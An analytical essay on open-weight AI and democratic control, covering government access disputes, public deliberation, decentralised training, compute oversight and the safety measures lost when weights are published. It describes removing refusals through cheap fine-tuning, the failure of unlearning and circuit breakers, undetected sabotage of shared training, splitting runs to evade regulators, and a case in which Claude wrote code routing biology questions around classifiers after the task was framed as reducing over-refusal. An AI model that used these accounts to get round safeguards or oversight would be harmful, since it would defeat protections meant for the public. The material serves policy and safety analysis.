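The better democratic argument for openness is that it reduces dependence. No company or government can cut people off from their own copy of a model, censor it or change it without their knowledge.

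This worry became real in June 2026, when an export-control order led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order barred only foreigners, but Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. The government had not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so the people who lost access could not read it. The White House's framework for AI is also unpublished. Landay sees the episode as a preview of how governments could use access to closed models as a bargaining chip in trade disputes.

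Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, argues that the power to revoke access comes from the contract for hosted access rather than from the model itself, and applies only to the developer's own customers. He is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the July letter. He compares users of closed AI to farmers who bought tractors but found that the manufacturer still controlled the software.

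Access to a model's weights also lets people reduce its censorship. DeepSeek's R1 avoided or gave official answers to many questions that are sensitive in China. Perplexity, an American search company, trained it further to answer them and published the result as R1 1776 in February 2025. Customers of a closed service cannot do this. People who use R1 as DeepSeek published it still get the censored answers, and many may not notice.

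In practice, the protection is weaker than the argument suggests. Most people do not run models themselves, and someone who uses K3 through a host can still lose access, although she can look for another host. An old copy also falls behind newer models. Krikorian himself thinks power is moving from the model to the harness, which determines what an application can access, remember and do. A user whose years of notes and preferences are stored in a closed harness is tied to its maker even if the model is open. He advises developers to store that information in portable formats and to keep a second model ready.

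### The consent objection

However, releasing a model affects people who never asked for it. Seger and colleagues warn that a single actor in control of a powerful technology can do great harm through a careless decision. They cite the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which followed a series of cost-cutting choices by BP, and expect competition to push AI companies towards similar mistakes.

If a developer publishes the weights of a model that turns out to be dangerous, the consequences may fall on people who do not use AI, in countries whose governments had no part in the decision. Voters can usually repeal a bad law after an election, but they can't recall published weights, so the developer has in effect decided for them and for later voters as well.

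The public can often benefit from a model without having access to it. Seger and colleagues give the example of a tool for discovering drugs, which someone could also use to find new poisons. Few people outside pharmaceutical research need such a tool. If a small group ran it under controls, everyone could still have the medicines.

Supporters of openness point out that closed developers don't ask for consent either. OpenAI did not hold a vote before releasing ChatGPT, and a company that withholds a model also makes a choice for everyone it excludes. They are right, but keeping a model closed is easier to reverse than releasing it openly. A government can order a closed service to change or stop, and can lift the order if it was wrong. Fable 5, for example, came back within three weeks. A legislature can also require a company to open a model later.

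Krikorian's more practical reply is that most of the companies publishing the strongest open models are outside the US government's reach, so if American voters chose to restrict releases, the rules would mainly affect American developers. This argument weakens the case for a national rule, but it doesn't show that anyone agreed to the releases.

The objection is also too broad if it covers every irreversible publication, since few people think scientists should need the public's permission to publish papers, or programmers to publish encryption software. Consent matters when the possible harm to others is grave, so the strength of the objection depends on how much danger a particular release adds. It is weak against a small model that can do nothing new, but it seems to me decisive against a model that would give many people a new way to cause mass casualties, whatever the developer's motives.

 

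### The dispute over government usage limits

Governments can hold copies of open models too, which matters when a developer tries to restrict how they use its models, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. In July 2025 Anthropic won a $200 million defence contract under which the government accepted the company's usage restrictions. Rosen reports in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that a Pentagon memorandum of January 2026 then ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all contracts within 180 days. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models, OpenAI quickly signed its own agreement, and in March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had previously used against foreign-linked suppliers such as Huawei.

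In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

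The appeal judges did not accuse Anthropic of bad faith. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes their view that the question turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". By the time of the ruling, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after installation. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The same fear of a remote supplier leads private users to want their own copies of models.

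Open weights also remove that fear for the Pentagon. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders note that the department had already deployed dozens of open-weight models, so it would have had AI even if every large company had refused to supply it. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies that agreed to provide AI for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. They include Nvidia, which offers its open Nemotron models, and Reflection, a startup working on open models that had not yet released one. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* interprets their inclusion as a push towards models that the military can inspect and modify.

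Grogan (2026) states the conclusion most bluntly in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, arguing that a government that holds the weights no longer depends on a vendor's policy. His paper is a polemic against closed developers, but this point follows directly from the licences. An agency can run OpenAI's gpt-oss on a network with no outside connection, and fine-tune it on secret data, without dealing with OpenAI. The safeguards OpenAI negotiated for its closed models reportedly include keeping them in the cloud and placing its own security-cleared engineers inside the Pentagon, neither of which would apply to gpt-oss.

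A developer can write limits into an open model's licence, but it has little means of enforcing them. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on a Llama model, although Meta's terms for Llama prohibited military use. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not switch the model off.

Whether the public loses anything here depends on how one regards the company's veto. Anthropic is unelected, and a private firm that overrules a lawful government decision is a poor example of democratic control. Schneier and Sanders, like Rosen, want the limits set in law. But Rosen also finds large gaps in the law. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is an internal directive, which officials can change without Congress, and neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's prohibited mass surveillance of foreigners. Until legislators fill those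 gaps, a supplier's refusal is one of the few obstacles left. It is a weak obstacle, since the Pentagon found a replacement almost at once, although moving off Claude took the department months of work. A government with no independent courts can download the same open weights and would face even less resistance.

### Publicly funded models

The public gets a say over AI only if someone deliberately arranges it. One way is for a public body to build the model. The best-known recent example is Apertus, which two Swiss federal universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, under the Apache 2.0 licence, with training code, checkpoints and the means to reconstruct the training data. The training text covers more than a thousand languages, and about 40% of it is not in English.

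The Apertus team honoured website owners' requests to keep their pages out of AI training, even when it had copies from before the request. This gave those owners an influence over the model that commercial developers rarely give them. Swiss taxpayers paid for the work, and their parliament, which funds the universities, can ask questions about it.

Public participation in the design was much more limited. Researchers chose the architecture, data and languages. They also drafted a charter of values for the model and then asked a small sample of Swiss residents whether they agreed with it, which gave those residents only modest influence. Apertus gives the public a developer that answers to public institutions, but the model is far less capable than the strongest ones and gives Swiss voters no control over them.

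Many more people helped make BLOOM, an earlier language model. According to Seger and colleagues, Hugging Face coordinated more than 1,000 volunteers over a year, with money from the French government, to build a model that works in 46 languages. The volunteers had a real part in the work, but they had chosen themselves, and most were specialists. Seger and colleagues regard self-selection as a weak basis for speaking on behalf of the public. The project also decided that complete freedom of use was a mistake and published BLOOM under a licence that forbids certain harmful uses, so the model does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

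### Asking a sample of the public

Seger and colleagues favour another approach, which they call representative deliberation. Organisers draw a group by lot so that it mirrors the population, give it access to experts, and let it discuss a question before it makes recommendations. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) name Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's Community Forums as first steps in this direction, and propose a scale of "democracy levels" for judging how democratic such exercises are.

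In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses during training to criticise and improve its own answers. The participants were chosen to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region. They voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. In total they contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The organisers turned the statements that had support across the different opinion groups into a public constitution.

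About half of the public constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written. The public version put more weight on impartiality and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained two small models, one on each constitution. They did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people rated them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on a standard test, and the two reflected similar political views.

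In March 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. The rest of the public constitution remained a research result. Anthropic's staff chose the question, decided how to turn votes into principles, and kept the right to ignore the outcome. The participants voted alone on a website, without the expert briefings and discussion that Seger and colleagues regard as normal for a citizens' assembly, so the results show people's first opinions more than their considered ones.

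Meta's forum on chatbots, held in 2023 with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, came closer to real deliberation. More than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed chatbots in small groups and could question experts. Their views were advisory. Such exercises also last only as long as the company's owner wants them. Seger and colleagues mention, for example, that Twitter had planned something similar before its sale in 2022.

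Both exercises dealt with how a chatbot should behave. Neither company asked its participants whether it should publish a model's weights.

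## Can AI be built without a central owner?

More than 1,000 volunteers helped to make BLOOM, but it was trained on one supercomputer near Paris. Whoever controls such a machine can decide what it trains and when it stops. Since about 2024, several startups have tried to remove that point of control by pooling computers that belong to many people and communicate over the ordinary internet. They have produced working models, but these are much smaller than the leading companies' models, and the projects are more centrally controlled than the startups advertise.

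### Why training normally needs one data centre

In standard training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different pieces of text. After every batch, each group calculates how the weights should change. The groups then average their changes so that the copies are identical again before the next step. They have to do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. The largest models don't fit on one chip, so chips also pass partial results to each other within each step.

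Data centres carry this traffic over special cabling at hundreds of gigabits per second. Internet connections are roughly a thousand times slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion weights, would take about 5,000 years over home connections using the standard method.

Because the chips work in step, one failure can stop all of them. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, note that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors. Meta owned the machines, so it could replace a faulty one and restart from the last saved copy. A project that borrows strangers' computers may lose one every few minutes.

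### Training apart and merging later

Google DeepMind published the best-known way round the problem in *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023). Each site receives a copy of the model and its own share of the data, trains alone for several hundred steps, then calculates the change in its weights. The sites average these changes and use the result to update a shared copy, and each site starts the next round from that copy. The update also carries over some momentum from earlier rounds, which worked better than plain averaging.

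For a model of 10 billion weights, stored in 4 bytes each, a full set of changes takes up 40 gigabytes, or 320 gigabits, and takes 320 seconds to send at 1 gigabit per second. If the sites training the model together did this after every step, a run of 100,000 steps would spend about a year on sending. Exchanging once every 500 steps cuts the sending time to an average of 0.64 seconds per step. Compressing each change from 4 bytes to 1 reduces this to 0.16 seconds, or less than five hours over the whole run. Each site must also receive the merged result, which doubles the time if its line can't send and receive at once. On a home connection that uploads at 60 megabits per second, sending the compressed changes takes about 22 minutes, or 2.7 seconds per step when averaged over 500 steps.

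Exchanging updates less often can make the model worse, because the copies drift apart while they train alone. Douillard and colleagues found that eight sites exchanging every 500 steps did slightly better than standard training on the same amount of data, but their largest model had only 400 million weights. Waiting 1,000 steps instead of 50 raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2.9%. Drift also grows with the number of sites. Based on later experiments, Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a third, and that 10,000 sites might need six times the compute of a single data centre for the same quality. The estimate for 10,000 sites is a rough extrapolation, since nobody has tried it.

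More recent methods cut the traffic further or cope better with unreliable machines. SparseLoCo, which a startup called Covenant AI used for its largest model, sends only the 64 biggest changes out of every 4,096 and saves the rest for later rounds. In Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), sites don't wait for one another, because a central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready and the others catch up when they can. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, the chips did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% under an improved version of the standard method. In real training runs, the method matched standard training for models of up to 9 billion weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also reports that Google's method trained a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions, over links of 2 to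 5 gigabits per second.

Google's work spreads out the machines but not the ownership. Kryś, Sharma and Egan's *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates many sites, from decentralised training, in which a community supplies the computers without a central coordinator. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres and owns it as fully as its other models. Large companies are interested in distributed training mainly because it is hard to find enough electricity in one place. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centres first.

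### The record of decentralised runs

These are the main runs in which separate parties supplied the hardware to train a language model from scratch. The compute figures are approximate, based on a common rule of six operations per weight per token of training text.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Tokens of text | Participants | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 approved sites at once | 6 × 10²² |
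| Consilience (2025) | Nous Research, on its Psyche network | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants only | 3 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70, up to 20 at once, open to anyone | 5 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 machines, open to anyone | 3 × 10²² |

Covenant-72B is the strongest of these. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion weights scored 65.6% after training on nearly twice as much text. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and Consilience scored 24.2%, about the same as random guessing on questions with four options. Covenant-72B did worse than Llama 2 on some tests of common sense. After fine-tuning for conversation, it solved 64%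 of a set of school mathematics problems, against 79% for a similar model trained on a single cluster. Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023, so the best decentralised model of early 2026 was roughly level with an open-weight model almost three years older.

Anyone could join the Covenant run, but each participant was expected to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, a data-centre server far beyond a hobbyist's budget. The Pluralis run came closer to the popular idea of volunteers at home, as most of its 330 machines had consumer graphics cards. Over 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The computers achieved 63% of the efficiency of a conventional cluster, and the model learned almost as well as one trained centrally.

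Decentralisation is easier in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and learns from its scores. Generating the attempts takes most of the computing, and separate computers can do it with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to train INTELLECT-2. The model started from QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had already trained, and Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 did worse than QwQ-32B. Prime Intellect then trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting.

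0G Labs (2026) disputes Covenant's record. The company says it trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025, using technology developed with China Mobile. Its announcement includes no benchmark scores. In March 2026 it began training the model again in public and promised to publish the weights. Until it publishes them, Covenant's is the largest run that outsiders can examine.

### How far the method can scale

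Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs up to the end of 2025 used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Covenant-72B used compute in the same range. The compute used in frontier runs has been growing about fivefold a year, so the gap with the leading models of late 2026 is probably several times wider.

Epoch AI expects finding enough computers to be a harder problem for decentralised training than bandwidth. Existing ways of saving bandwidth could be combined, and larger models can suffer less from slow links, because the calculations grow faster than the traffic when a model is split between machines. The largest pool of donated computing power ever assembled belonged to Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. At its peak rate, 100 days of training would come to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the amount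 used to train GPT-4. The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. These comparisons suggest that decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger.

Such a wide range is of little use for predicting what will happen. People gave Folding@home spare time on computers they already owned, and Bitcoin miners invest because they get paid. A training network needs expensive chips and has no comparably reliable income. Kryś and colleagues counted about $145 million of venture capital in the main startups by mid-2025, less than the estimated cost of the chips used for a single Chinese open-weight model's final training run.

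The compute used in decentralised training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, and at that rate they would catch up with the frontier in five or six years. Growth has been slower in the runs of 2026. Covenant-72B used less than twice the compute of Consilience, and Pluralis-8B used far less than either. Epoch AI expected no catch-up this decade even if the earlier growth continued, and its forecast looks sound. Kryś and colleagues add that if a technique for improving decentralised training beats the methods used by companies with large data centres, those companies can usually adopt it.

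### Who controls the projects

Contributors of computing power have had little say over what they were building. Covenant AI chose the architecture and the data for its model, changed the training schedule when fewer people than expected took part, and handled the conversational fine-tuning itself. Prime Intellect decided who could contribute to INTELLECT-1. Nous Research publishes Psyche's models under the name of a foundation, but the Consilience run was also limited to approved participants.

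Open participation needs a way to catch people who submit useless or harmful work. In Covenant's system, Gauntlet, a validator tests a sample of the submitted updates in each round. It measures how well the model predicts a small batch of text before and after applying an update, and ranks contributors by the improvement. Each contributor is assigned a portion of the data. If an update improves predictions more on other text than on that portion, the contributor has probably copied someone else's work and gets a negative score. The system then scales down unusually large updates so that nobody can dominate the average. On average, about 24 participants submitted updates and 17 had them accepted.

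These checks are good at detecting laziness but less suited to detecting sabotage, because an update could improve ordinary predictions while also teaching the model some hidden behaviour that the test batch never triggers. Pluralis instead relies on a gatekeeper program, the Authorizer, which verifies the software on each machine that requests to join and assigns it a part of the model. There is only one Authorizer, so whoever runs it can decide who takes part.

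In Pluralis's system, each machine holds only one of seven parts of the model, and Avraham and colleagues say that no participant ever has the complete weights. In future they want to make it impossible to extract the weights, so that the contributors can keep the income from the model. Such a model would have many owners but would not be open-weight, and its users would depend on the network much as Claude's users depend on Anthropic. In the 2026 run, though, Pluralis's own services saved checkpoints, which suggests that the company could assemble the whole model.

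Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own cryptocurrency, TAO. Many cryptocurrency projects let holders vote in proportion to the tokens they own, which gives the richest holders the most power. Trading has a similar effect on Bittensor, because buying and selling the tokens of a project, called a subnet, changes how many new tokens the network issues to it. Three people jointly control upgrades to the network.

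This arrangement broke down in April 2026, a month after Covenant AI published its results. The company's founder, Sam Dare, announced that it was leaving Bittensor and called the three-person structure "decentralization theatre". According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), he accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of controlling the group, cutting off the company's token income and selling tokens to pressure it. TAO fell 15% within two hours.

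Steeves denied most of this the next day. He said he had no power to suspend a subnet's income, and that he had sold less than 1% of his investment in Dare's teams because their subnets were not running. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) notes that he did not answer the claim that he controls the three-person group. Outsiders can't determine his motives, but he accepted that his sales had changed the subnets' income, so a large investor can affect a project's funding without a vote or a hearing.

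The network's rules failed to prevent the governance dispute, but users kept access to the model because Covenant AI had already published its checkpoints under the Apache licence.

### Buterin's case for defensive technology

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, argues for decentralising powerful technology. He calls his position "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, without giving more power to a central authority. His examples include pocket devices that detect airborne viruses, vaccines with published recipes that any modern hospital could make, and cryptography that lets people prove something about themselves without revealing the underlying data.

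He thinks defence and decentralisation depend on each other. Communities that can easily protect themselves have less need of a ruler, but where attack is easy, people live with a constant risk of disaster or accept a strong protector who may never give up power. He distrusts central control as a safety measure because the centre can be dangerous too, and cites government-funded research that may have caused the Covid pandemic. He also rejects a general slowdown of technology, because delay does great harm and whoever cheats gets ahead.

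This position is much more demanding than support for open models. Buterin criticises "decentralized AI" enthusiasts who give too little attention to defence, and says they have no good answer to the danger that AI systems take power from humans altogether. A training run such as Covenant's meets only half of his test, because it shares out the work of making a model but does nothing in itself to make attacks harder.

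Critics concerned about AI safety replied that powerful AI may arrive within a few years, before anyone can build these defences. Buterin found this the strongest objection to his view and answered it with two proposals. He would begin with legal liability, mainly for people who use AI, but also for the companies that develop and host it and perhaps for owners of poorly secured equipment that an AI takes over. If that were not enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military, signed a new approval every week. The approval would cover all the chips or none, so nobody could use it to punish a particular company or country.

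The fallback is surprisingly centralised for an argument against central power, although its signatories would control only a single decision. It also exempts consumer hardware, to avoid putting kill switches in people's laptops. Pluralis has shown that consumer graphics cards can train a model together, so some training could continue through a pause. This hardly matters at the current scale, and Buterin does not aim to stop everything. It would matter more if consumer networks grew as large as Folding@home.

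### Can regulators still find the training?

Many proposals for controlling advanced AI assume that training needs a large, visible data centre. For example, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of superhuman AI, propose in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips should be registered with a coalition of states. Low-communication training makes such rules easier to evade. Kryś and colleagues describe "compute structuring", in which a developer splits a large run into smaller jobs at different cloud companies so that no single job attracts attention. The companies would have to share information to notice it. Watching network traffic might not help, since the sites in the INTELLECT-1 run exchanged updates only about every 38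 minutes and could have waited longer.

Stopping a decentralised training run could be as hard as finding it, because if no company operates the network, a court or regulator has nobody to order to switch it off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. It also cites the sceptic Mueller, who considers AI computing to be ordinary distributed computing and thinks governing it would require control over computing infrastructure everywhere.

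The existing runs do not support Mueller's conclusion. Covenant's participants exchanged updates through storage run by one American company, Cloudflare, and Pluralis controlled which machines could join its run. An authority that wanted to stop either run would have known whom to contact. Each Covenant participant used eight B200 processors, which have slightly more computing power than 16 H100s, so each would have had to register under MIRI's proposal. A large company's run would be even easier to find. If it used 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites, each site would need about as much electricity as a large power station produces.

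Each of Pluralis's home computers is far below any plausible limit. A project that recruits strangers can hardly stay secret, but knowing about it doesn't give regulators a way to shut down thousands of private machines. Against developers who hide their work, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends protecting whistleblowers, tracking chips, examining companies' accounts, and limiting a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Memory matters because a site that trains a full copy of a large model has to hold all of it. Splitting the model between machines, as Pluralis does, weakens that limit but makes the machines depend more on fast communication.

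Kryś and colleagues expect control over chips to remain useful, because low-communication training changes where the computation happens without reducing how much is needed. They also think it could make use of data that owners won't hand over, such as private conversations or recordings from cars, since each owner could train on its own machines and share only the weight changes. Training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of the 10²⁵ operations at which European Union law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A network with Folding@home's peak power could pass that threshold in less than two months, if its organisers could persuade enough people to contribute suitable chips.

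## Which safety controls are lost when weights are published, and can others replace them?

A regulator can stop a training run that it finds in time, but nobody can stop people using the weights once they are public. Most of the safety measures that closed developers use also no longer work, because they act on requests that pass through the company's servers.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Four months later it published the weights of gpt-oss. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could not reverse this release, and that people were downloading the larger gpt-oss model more than three million times a month.

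| What a closed developer can do after release | What remains once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Monitor how people use the model | Companies that host the model can monitor their own customers; nobody sees private copies |
| Filter requests and answers with separate programs | The developer can publish the filters too, but anyone running the model can switch them off |
| Check customers' identities and ban accounts | A host can ban its customers, who can then download the weights or try another host |
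| Repair faults | The developer can publish a new version, which users may ignore |
| Withdraw the model | Websites can delete their copies, but existing downloads keep working |
| Rely on the model's training to refuse harmful requests | The refusals come with the weights until somebody removes them |

Tse and colleagues argue that optional filters still prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated attackers and give other companies a starting point for their own protections. Hosts can also take over part of the developer's role, and most people use the largest open-weight models through a host. But someone planning serious harm has the strongest reason to run a private copy, so hosts are least likely to see the most dangerous users.

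### What Anthropic's monitoring caught

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). This figure covers every kind of violation, including use from countries where the company offers no service, so it is a poor measure of how many users were dangerous. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is more informative because it describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names and countries and does not claim that any of them intended harm.

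One investigation began in May 2026, when a classifier, a program that screens requests, blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, and a military research institute was to do the work. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed its findings to other AI companies and to governments.

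The operator returned within days and changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code because the operator had described the task as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu viruses that had adapted to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this subject on its stronger models, so the researcher used two old, weak ones. Anthropic judged that these models gave mainly clerical help. In a third case, the classifiers blocked nothing, and Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen its defences against the immune system.

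The other two cases concerned venoms and toxins. The classifier let most of that work through by design, because it targets known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that a filter cannot reliably judge a scientist's intent, and that strong biological capabilities can be offered safely only through programmes for vetted users. That conclusion suits a company that sells closed models, but it is more credible because Anthropic's evidence comes from its own failures.

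Monitoring therefore gave Anthropic a chance to notice, investigate and warn others, although it did not reliably stop the work. If the work had been done on a private copy of an open-weight model, Anthropic would have had no blocked request to investigate. It met this limit in a separate case involving software for jamming and targeting air defences. The user, whom Anthropic believes to be a Chinese defence researcher, was also running another model on an internal network. Anthropic could ban the user's Claude account but could do nothing about the other model.

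### How easily people can remove refusals

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests late in training, after it has learned most of what it knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that such late training usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves the abilities intact. This would explain why a little more training can remove the wrapper.

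In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo less likely to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. The same approach worked on Meta's Llama 2. Commonly used, harmless training data also weakened refusals, so a company that fine-tunes a model for customer service may damage the model's safeguards without noticing.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) uses this experiment to argue against restricting open weights. Because people could alter a closed model through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, it argues that the weakness lies in fine-tuning and would remain if publishing weights were banned. This is a fair criticism of the view that closed models are safe by nature. But OpenAI can inspect the data customers submit, test the altered model and shut it down. Researchers don't yet have a reliable way to detect harmful data that customers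 have disguised, but a closed developer still has several chances to intervene.

Results for open weights have improved little since then. According to Casper and colleagues, who count only independent tests, safeguards now withstand at most several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Inventors often report that their safeguards survive thousands of examples or more, but outsiders then break them much sooner. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

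The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or motive to remove a model's safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. But an unskilled user can use a copy that a skilled team has already altered and published. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since its release. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models.

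### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers try to make safeguards harder to remove. In one approach, the developer simulates hostile fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights until such fine-tuning has less effect. Another, called circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects so that the model cannot answer coherently. Unlearning methods try to erase particular knowledge from a finished model.

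Unlearning has performed poorly in independent tests. Tse and colleagues report that it tends to hide knowledge without removing it, and that training on as few as ten unrelated examples has restored what leading methods were supposed to erase. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of hostile training.

Casper and colleagues found that defences which withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to reduce a model's general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues left one prominent method out of their comparison because it took a lot of compute to run and had done poorly on general knowledge and fluency in earlier tests. A developer who wants people to use its model has little reason to accept that loss, especially when competitors publish models without such defences.

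The strength of a defence is also hard to judge, because the result depends on the attacker's data, settings and patience, and a safeguard that holds against one kind of tampering may fail against another. Casper and colleagues suggest that these methods might work better if developers applied them for longer or during the main phase of training. They also acknowledge that training a finished model may never deeply remove some kinds of knowledge.

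### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Filtering the training data relies on the fact that a model cannot recover knowledge it never acquired, though someone can still teach it that knowledge later. *Deep Ignorance* is the most thorough public test of this approach. O'Brien and colleagues, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch that differed only in their training text.

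The filter flagged every training document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from about 24,000 documents on sensitive biology. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded all the flagged documents, 8% to 9% of the total. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents for the last phase of training and let the harmless ones back in. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

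The researchers then tested the models on biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about weapons. On the standard test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, against 25% for random guessing, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On a harder version that did not show the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance in other subjects did not measurably decline.

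After 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biology text, the filtered models still knew much less about the missing subject than the unfiltered model. Defences added after training failed more than ten times sooner. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not affect the filtered models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites the tenfold advantage in its discussion of safer open-weight models.

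O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about how much protection this gives. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who can run a hundred training steps can probably run several thousand more with little extra effort. They think the real obstacle may be the data. The test and document collection they used cost more than $200,000 to make, even though it is fairly harmless, and someone who wanted instructions for an actual weapon would need expert help to assemble the material.

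A more basic weakness of filtering is that it doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well when they were given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, and the two methods together were stronger than either alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

How much this matters is debatable. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could read it without a model's help. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that experts search better than novices, and that nobody has tested whether a model trained on a subject is also better at finding information about it than one that wasn't. If it is, removing the knowledge would still give some protection against novices with internet access.

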